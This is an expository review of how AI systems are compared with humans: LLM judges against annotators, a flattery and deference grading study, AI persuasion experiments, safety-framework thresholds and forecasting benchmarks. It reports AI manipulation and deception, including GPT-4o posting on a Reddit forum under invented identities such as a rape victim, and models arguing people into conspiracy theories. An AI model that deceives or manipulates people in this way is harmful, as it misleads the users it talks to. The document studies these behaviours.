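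The model's lower limit is its agreement with the majority. This differs from its accuracy only on items the majority gets wrong, where repeating the majority's answer counts as correct and giving the correct answer counts as wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model is more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the majority's wrong one. If so, its agreement with the majority can't exceed its accuracy. The perfect model in the example has a lower limit of 97.2%, which is above 93.8%, so it passes.

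The method was applied to published results on two language tasks. The first, SNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With five annotators and 10,000 test items, the average annotator could be at most 90.4% accurate, while the model SemBERT agreed with the majority on 91.9% of items. The second task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and StructBERT scored 97.1%, above the limit of 96.0%. On a harder version with five grades of sentiment, none of the listed models exceeded the limit.

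They also calculated how confident one can be that such a lead isn't due to luck in the choice of test items. The confidence was 99.99% for SemBERT and only 62% for StructBERT, whose test had fewer than a fifth as many items. Both figures use the closer, approximate limit without self-pairs and depend on the two assumptions holding.

### When the raters share a mistake

The model that copies the majority agrees with it on every item, so the calculated lower limit on its accuracy is 100%, but it is right only 97.2% of the time. The assumption about the model fails completely, because the model is wrong whenever the majority is. The verdict that it beats the average rater happens to be true here, since 97.2% is more than 90%.

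The verdict can be false when raters share a misconception. Suppose three raters all get nine items in ten right, and the tenth is a trick question that fools two of them, though not always the same two. Each rater is right 93.3% of the time on average, and any two agree on 93.3% of items. The formula puts the limit for the average rater at 97.8%. A model that has learned the popular answer to every trick question agrees with the majority on every item and passes, but it is right on only 90% of items, which is worse than the average rater. A perfect model agrees with the majority on 90% of items and fails.

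A model could come to share the raters' mistakes by training on their labels, or by reading a lot of text that contains the same myths. Xu and colleagues tested their two assumptions by paying ten people to say which colour or shape was most common in each of 100 images, where the correct answer could be found by counting. Both assumptions held, but the models in that test learned from computer-generated images whose contents were known. Language models learn largely from what people write, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes as people. The paper recommends collecting a small set of known correct answers wherever possible to test the assumptions, and for a language model this seems essential.

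The average rater is also a modest benchmark. In the original example, the majority vote of the three raters is right 97.2% of the time, so a model could be better than the average rater and still worse than the majority vote.

### LLM judges that agree with people more than people do

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with people on 1,994 items. Each item paired an answer to a question with a reference answer, and raters scored how well the two matched as 0, 0.5 or 1. Three expert annotators scored every item. They first practised on 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy to continue. Their average kappa of 0.801 is therefore a figure for trained raters with a reference answer, and untrained people would probably agree less.

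A judge first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the annotators' mean score, and 36 did. Han and colleagues then averaged the judge's kappa with each annotator and calculated

$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They counted the 23 judges within one standard deviation of the mean as "human-like". Four more were above that range, and these they named "super-consistent".

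The distinction between the super-consistent and human-like groups is weak. Bagel-34b was classed as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 was classed as human-like with a slightly higher kappa of 0.806. This could happen because the researchers recalculated the human average for each judge's group. Three annotators also make only three pairs, which are very few for estimating a standard deviation. With a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations, no judge is classed as super-consistent.

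Han and colleagues give two explanations for super-consistency and say that their benchmark can't be used to distinguish between them. The judges may find the correct score more reliably than any single annotator, like the perfect model that agrees with each rater 90% of the time. Or they may follow the majority view and miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ, which would make them more like the model that copies the majority.

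Some newer models agreed less with human raters than older models did. The correlation with the annotators' mean score was 0.880 for Llama 3 70B, 0.868 for the 3.1 version, 0.860 for 3.3 and 0.802 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5-chat, at 0.809, was well below GPT-4.5, at 0.874, and about the same as the much older GPT-4.

Greater accuracy alone would not explain why the newer models agree less with the annotators. In the example, a model with independent errors that improves from 90% to 100% correct goes from 87.8% to 97.2% agreement with the majority. For agreement to fall as accuracy rises, the older model must have shared some of the annotators' mistakes. Agreement may also have fallen because a newer judge is worse at this particular task or draws the line for half marks in a different place. To find out, experts would have to settle the items on which old and new judges differ, without knowing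 which judge gave which score. Han and colleagues propose a similar test for the super-consistent judges, using artificial items with an unambiguous answer.

### One person or the average of many

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with a consensus of raters to the agreement between individual raters. This makes the judge look better than it is, because individual quirks and mistakes partly cancel out in a consensus, which makes it easier to agree with. In the example, a model exactly as good as one rater agrees with the majority on 87.8% of items, while two raters agree on 82%, so the model seems almost six points better than people. A model that was right only 84% of the time would seem to match them.

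*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) compared the ratings of an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with those of 16 managers. Both rated the same AI-written business advice for ten scenarios on four five-point scales. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean ratings, while pairs of managers correlated at 0.158 on average. The researchers concluded that the judge agrees with the managers' collective opinion more consistently than the managers agree with one another.

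How much of this gap comes from averaging? If the raters correlate with each other at $r$, then averaging $k$ of them multiplies a judge's correlation by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

For 16 managers and an $r$ of 0.158 this is 2.2, so the judge would correlate at about 0.33 with a typical single manager. That is still twice the correlation between two managers, but in the published numbers it appears more than four times as high. The estimate is rough because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, while the study used ranks and had only ten scenarios.

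The remaining lead could be real, since a judge whose scores are less noisy than a manager's would agree with each manager more than the managers agree with one another. But the judge was also much harsher, with an average score of 3.53 against the managers' 4.58, and it came within one point of their mean only 57.5% of the time. A judge that gave everything 4.5 would probably have come that close more often, without telling good advice from bad. A difference in strictness doesn't affect a rank correlation, but it matters if a score has to clear a fixed threshold.

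Averaging the human ratings reversed the result in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026). Five LLM judges and three people rated answers in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which has verifiable criteria, the people correlated with each other at 0.474. The judges appeared worse than people when compared with individual raters, at 0.418, but better when compared with the mean of all three, at 0.519, which is also the value the formula gives. For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues hold one rater out and compare both that rater and the judge with the mean of the other two. On average, the judges were then slightly worse than people.

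The judges did much worse on language quality and on whether answers contained made-up content, two criteria that the paper treats as subjective. On these, the judges' correlation with people was only 58% and 66%, respectively, of people's correlation with each other, even though the judges agreed with each other about as well as the people did. A panel of judges can therefore look reliable because its members make the same mistakes.

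Some studies publish enough data for both comparisons. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its LLM judges with the combined labels of five experts, which has the usual flaw, but it also reports their agreement with each expert. Kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between the judges and individual experts, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between experts, so here the conclusion that the judges are about as consistent as people seems sound.

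### Checking the graders of alignment tests

Researchers now rely heavily on LLM judges to test whether models behave as people intend, and they usually justify this by showing that the judge agrees with people. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or offering to replace their friends. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies against nine written requirements. Six people labelled 90 replies to validate the grader, with two people labelling each reply. The grader agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Both figures measure agreement with individuals, so the comparison avoids the consensus error.

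A follow-up with 20 new replies for each requirement showed how much an overall figure can hide.

| Requirement not to | Two people agree | Grader and person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate human speech, such as hesitations | 75% | 82.5% |
| Express emotions | 85% | 92.5% |
| Defer to users who are wrong | 80% | 70% |
| Flatter | 90% | 70% |
| All nine requirements | 86.7% | 82.2% |

The grader agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with each other on some requirements, and much less often on others. With only 20 pairs of human labels in each row, the true rate behind the 75% could easily be anywhere from 53% to 89%, so the differences in the first two rows may be due to chance. The gap on flattery is more worrying, and two other LLM judges did even worse on that requirement, at 65%. Huang and colleagues conclude that flattery is the hardest requirement to grade automatically.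 They are probably right, although a grader that detected flattery too subtle for the raters to notice would also have agreed with them less. The same doubt arises wherever raters can't fully follow the work they grade.

The choice of grader also changed the results. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader, Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of the requirements checked. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, it broke 41.2%. The ranking of models stayed almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two graders. The test is therefore fairly reliable for comparing models, but not for measuring how often a model breaks the rules.

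High agreement between the grader and the annotators shows that the grader applies the written requirements much as the research group would. The annotators belonged to that group and worked from the same requirements as the grader, and the researchers had revised the wording until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. The agreement does not show that the requirements are the right ones, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their code reflects "normative choices that not everyone shares".

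### Mistakes and differences of opinion

So far the example has assumed that every item has a correct answer. Suppose the three raters instead decide whether a reply is too flattering, and that on every item 90% of the population holds one view and 10% the other. Two people picked at random will agree on 82% of items, as before. Kappa and the share of items on which all three raters agree (73%) will also be the same. You can't tell from these figures whether the 10% made a mistake or have different standards.

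The meaning of an agreement score depends on whether raters disagree about facts or values. If the question is factual, the majority answer is an estimate of the truth, and more raters or better evidence will improve it. If raters differ in their values, the majority answer is only the more common opinion, which a larger panel would measure more precisely without making it any more correct. The bounds that Xu and colleagues derived don't apply to disagreements about values, because they concern accuracy against a correct answer, and here there isn't one. For the same reason, a model can't be "better than human" in the sense of being right more often.

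Many questions mix fact and opinion. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot deferred too much to a user may disagree about whether the user was wrong, which someone can look up, or about how bluntly a chatbot should correct people. An evaluator can ask about each separately. Having people rate some items again a few weeks later also helps, because careless errors tend to change, while opinions mostly stay the same and recur when the same people rate similar items. A shared factual misconception would be just as stable, so the evaluator should also show raters the relevant evidence and see whether they change their minds.

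When the disagreement is about values, a single label per item discards the information that matters. Han and colleagues suggest using human-like judges for content moderation and ethical assessment, to preserve the natural variation in people's judgments. But a human-like judge still returns one score per item. It disagrees with people about as often as they disagree with each other, but not necessarily on the same items or for the same reasons. Similarly, the simulated Norwegian pupils matched the real pupils' average but got different questions wrong.

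An evaluator could instead publish each rater's labels and report the model's agreement with different groups of raters separately. Another option is to ask the model what share of people would say yes, which tests its calibration. Both approaches need many more than three raters per item, because a view held by one person in ten would be missing from three raters' labels 73% of the time.

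## Persuasion compared with human persuaders

To measure persuasion, experimenters usually have listeners rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They count any change, whether towards the truth or away from it. A control group talks about something neutral, since answers can drift even when nobody argues. If the listeners' average rating rises from 40 to 54 and the control group's rises from 40 to 41, the persuasive effect is 13 points.

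Persuasion is scored by listeners' reactions, so the scale can still separate models that all outperform the best human persuader. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and also differed from each other, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Listeners' starting views do limit the scale, because someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points.

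### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader in four preregistered studies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners in total. Three of the studies concerned ten positions on British policy. Listeners exchanged typed messages with a person or a model, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that strategy the most effective. The expert persuaders could prepare in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000.

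| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | Laypeople who came through a four-round persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about 1.5 hours of practice on the platform | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Also practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at key moments | 4.1 |

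The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because their experience doesn't transfer well to typed conversation. Coaching didn't help the debaters much either. Persuaders did no worse when they reported using mostly stories, shared values or open questions than when they led with information, so it seems unlikely that people lost because they relied on stories and rapport while the models relied on facts.

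Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who was more persuasive than the AI, so its percentile rank is the highest possible. The AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6 points, more than six times the standard deviation between persuaders of the same kind, which they put at about 0.7 points. The lead looks much smaller on the attitude scale. The AI's average effect in the first two studies was 13.9 points, so a listener who would otherwise have ended at 50 would end at about 64 after talking to the AI and at about 59 after talking to an elite debater.

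The fourth study measured how much of a £1 bonus each listener gave to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations.

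### Skill or volume

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. The elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI at human speed and length. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\bar M_t}{1-p_t}$$

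Here $\bar E$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar M_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The new target is 45 words, which would bring the model's final average to 51.

The constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds. It was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points) and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, but found it more human-like.

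Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and people. This part of the evidence is correlational. The constrained condition changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, seems to conflict with this result, but both can be right. Telling a model to be concise cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18, with no detectable loss of persuasive effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced the effect sharply. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 37 claims to 12 lowers it by 4.2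 points, then going from 26 to 18 should lower it by only about 1.5, too little for that experiment to detect reliably.

In these results, "better than human" mostly refers to how much information the AI can supply in the time available. Whether that advantage should count depends on the purpose of the comparison.

The argument for comparing at equal length is that it isolates skill. The tie suggests that these models have no method of persuasion that good debaters lack. An equal-length comparison is also a better guide to settings where volume is limited. A 294-word message takes about two minutes to say aloud, so the AI would probably lose much of its lead in a spoken conversation. A platform could try to get the same result by capping the length and speed of messages. If a future model beat debaters at equal length, it would have a new kind of advantage, which an unconstrained test could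 easily miss.

The argument against slowing the model down is that nobody who wanted to persuade people would do it. A quick typist needs about five minutes to write 294 words, and the listener responds to the whole message rather than the skill in each word. An AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which the experiment leaves out.

For estimating risk, the unconstrained result is the better starting point, because it tests the system people would use. But the human persuaders should also work under realistic conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more facts per minute and might close some of the gap.

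### One point or 21

A model's rank against human persuaders doesn't determine how much it changes opinions in use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

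The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The two conditions differed in whether people had a conversation devoted to the subject. The experiment had no human persuaders, and adding some would not have explained the gap between the two effects. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

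*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

Even a model's rank against human persuaders can change with the setting. Linch describes two tests of GPT-4o based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. When researchers in Zurich covertly posted its arguments on the forum itself, it reached the 98th. But some of its accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so the higher figure reflects deception as well as skill in arguing.

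Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships, holding attention and influencing a mass audience, and guesses that current AI falls between the median person and the median professional, well below what the debate results suggest. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI influence in the world than to experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise contrasts the strong experimental results with a lack of evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Successful covert campaigns would be hard to detect, so this absence is weaker evidence than a field experiment like the one by Velez and colleagues.

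### Human comparisons in safety frameworks

AI developers set out in their safety frameworks which capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels for persuasion, most of them defined by comparison with people or their writing.

| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
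| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Whatever it would take to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI reasoned that a model could be dangerous without being more persuasive than people, because of the volume of content it could produce. Highly persuasive content is normally rare because it takes people a lot of effort to make, whereas a model could generate content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

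The levels mattered because OpenAI could release a model only if it was at Medium or below once safeguards were in place. An evaluator can test for Medium by having people talk to randomly chosen partners, and the models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were clearly past that point. But the framework gave no example of a country-wide change agent and no test for one. World-class debaters may not be the right stand-in, since a national leader's influence depends on fame, trust and an audience of millions, so a model could beat every available human persuader without anyone knowing whether it had reached High.

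The framework called its Critical level a "superhuman persuasive threat", but defined it by what share of people would act and how much they would give up, not by comparison with human persuaders. No result described here comes close to that level. In the donation study, the share of listeners who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and they gave at most £1.

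OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a tracked category and did not list it among the areas for further research. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without going through them one by one, and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. In its announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

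An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, since the risk is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. That argument is fair for the High level but less convincing for Critical, which the 2023 version described as a weapon for controlling nation-states. Such a capability could plausibly cause severe harm even by the new definition, and the difficulty of measuring it is a reason for more research. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* again lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence and loss of control.

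### What an absolute measure would report

An absolute measure would describe the effects of a model's persuasion without comparing them to a human's. The size of the effect is the easiest part to measure, since experimenters already compare listeners with a control group. Experimenters should also report listeners' initial views and the kind of conversation they had.

The persuasive effects mostly faded over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners from the three policy studies again a median of ten months later, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

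Behaviour needs to be measured separately from attitudes, because attitudes are a poor guide to it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. People who felt they had learned a lot changed their attitudes more, but were no more likely to sign. A developer who tested only attitudes could therefore misidentify the most dangerous model.

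A measure of persuasion should also record whether what the model says is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that listeners' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and listeners trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies. Persuasive answers can also distort the verdicts of people who rate a model's answers in an evaluation.

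GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracies, which is evidence about its willingness to persuade, not its ability. These need to be measured separately because a model that refuses might still be very persuasive if someone got around its safeguards, and a model that persuades when instructed might never try to do so unasked. Only the question of whether a model would try to persuade people unasked concerns alignment directly.

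Finally, the effect on a population depends on reach. If a fraction $r$ of people have the conversation, it moves them by $e$ points on average, and a fraction $d$ of that effect remains when it matters, then

$$\text{average shift}=r\times e\times d$$

If one voter in twenty had a conversation like those in the policy studies ten months before an election, the remaining shift among those voters would be 1.9 points, or about 0.1 points averaged across all voters. Repeated conversations might add to this, but nobody has yet shown by how much. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is even harder.

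AI can also have an advantage in the cost of reaching people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no distinguishable difference in effect between a chatbot and a video of a human persuader, either immediately or after five weeks. The paper also estimated the cost of reaching voters, and Simon gives the result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures, a model that only equals people at persuasion could still change more votes for the same money.

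## Calibration and forecasting

Forecasting is unusual among evaluation tasks because forecasts are scored against actual events, so the scores are meaningful without a human comparison. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When it gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, rain should follow about 70% of the time.

Researchers also use "calibration" to mean a match between a model's probabilities and the spread of opinion among people. If 70 people in 100 find a joke offensive, a model calibrated in this sense gives "offensive" a probability of 70%. Simulated survey respondents need this kind of calibration, while weather forecasts need probabilities that match outcomes. When a question has a correct answer, a model can be well calibrated in one sense and poorly calibrated in the other, and the two measures diverge further as models become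 more accurate than people.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of calibration to outcomes is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts a model's $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, meaning the probability the model gave its preferred answer, and calculates

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, acc is the share that were correct and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the bins are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.05.

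A low ECE doesn't show that a model knows anything. If a certain kind of event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE of zero. The Brier score also takes into account whether the forecaster can tell the events apart. It is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Grouping together the forecasts that gave the same probability splits the score into three parts:

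$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-o_i)^2=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts of probability $p_k$. The share of events that happened is $\bar o_k$ within group $k$ and $\bar o$ across all groups. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, and resolution is the credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

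The table compares three forecasters on the same events, half of which happen.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correctly sorts events into equal groups at 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Same groups, but says 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | 0.15 |

The top two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only one of them is useful. The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row has the worst ECE but still easily beats the one who always says 50%, so someone who chose between those two by ECE alone would pick the worse one.

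### Matching the spread of opinion

In many language tests, the outcome in the ECE formula is a human label, usually the one most annotators chose. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes no sense when people disagree for good reasons. They imagine an oracle that knows exactly how people will split on every item. If 60% of people choose one label, the oracle gives that label a probability of 60%. Because the majority label counts as correct, the oracle's preferred answer is always right, and its 60% confidence looks 40 points too low. The oracle therefore gets a bad calibration score even though it reproduces human opinion perfectly.

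They demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, whose makers took sentence pairs from SNLI and similar tests, picked those on which earlier annotators had been split, and collected 100 new labels for each. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the time. As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose the distance between the model's probabilities $f_c$ and the shares of people $\pi_c$ choosing each label:

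$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c|f_c-\pi_c|$$

The oracle scores 0 on this measure and RoBERTa scores 0.26. A standard correction for overconfidence cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, so a developer who looked only at ECE would have thought the problem was nearly solved. But RoBERTa's distance from people fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction reduced the number of large errors, but also the number of items on which RoBERTa matched people exactly.

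Human disagreement can also help a model learn. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) asked 480 people, about six per image, to answer yes, no or unsure for each digit from 0 to 9 on images of digits. The answers were turned into soft labels, which record how opinion was divided instead of only the most common choice. Some of the images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On the MNIST images that divided people, the paper compared small neural networks trained on soft labels with networks trained on the majority's choice. In one type of network, the divergence from human opinion was 0.67 with soft labels and 1.66 with majority labels, where 0 is a perfect match.

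The soft labels also slightly improved that network's accuracy against the original MNIST labels, which come from the writing process itself. Accuracy was 74% after training on soft labels, 70% on majority labels, and 72% on the original labels. The improvement is plausible because people tend to hesitate over images that really are ambiguous. The experiment used only small networks and simple images, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for language or medical scans.

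Their paper also gives an example in which the two targets differ. Someone asked to write a 7 produces a digit that most other people read as a 1. The writer intended a 7, so a model that has learned enough about handwriting to classify it as a 7 will be wrong by the human labels. The new majority label differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images.

### When the two targets conflict

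Suppose people split 60/40 on a question that has a correct answer, and a model is 99% sure of that answer. If the model is right 99% of the time when it is this confident, its average Brier score on such questions is about 0.01. By the measure that Baan and colleagues propose, its distance from people on this question is 0.39 if the majority is right and 0.59 if it is wrong.

A model that copies people's 60/40 split has a distance of 0 from the human distribution. If the majority is right on 60% of these questions, the model is also calibrated to outcomes, but its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Training a more accurate model to match people on these questions would make its forecasts worse.

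On a factual question, the model should try to predict the outcome, regardless of how people's answers are divided. It should match the distribution of human answers when the evaluator wants to predict people's reactions, as in simulated surveys, or when the labels express values or open interpretations and there is no correct answer. Most of the disagreements in ChaosNLI are probably matters of interpretation, because the sentences can be read in more than one way.

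Evaluators can avoid much of the conflict between accuracy and agreement with people by asking a model separately how likely a claim is to be true and what share of people would agree with it. A model can assign a 99% probability to a claim being false and still estimate that 40% of people believe it. Keeping these estimates separate matters for judging alignment, because a model that reported only a 60% probability that the claim was false, when its evidence supported 99%, would conceal how strong that evidence was.

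### Parity on ForecastBench

Forecasting questions have outcomes that nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts such questions to AI systems and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and conflict records. The other half are "market" questions, taken from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they reported that superforecasters beat the best model on a set of 200 questions (p < 0.001).

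In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and got one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As with the Finnish Turing test, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none.

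AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on market questions too. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgment about one-off events. Another 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, and the institute expected many of them to stay there. However, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, and only one still was by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

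The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It added that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the evidence supports parity better than an AI lead. It also noted that the benchmark isn't saturated, since an AI system could still exceed the superforecasters' accuracy.

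### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, objects mainly to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human score from a single exercise in July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific enough to check.

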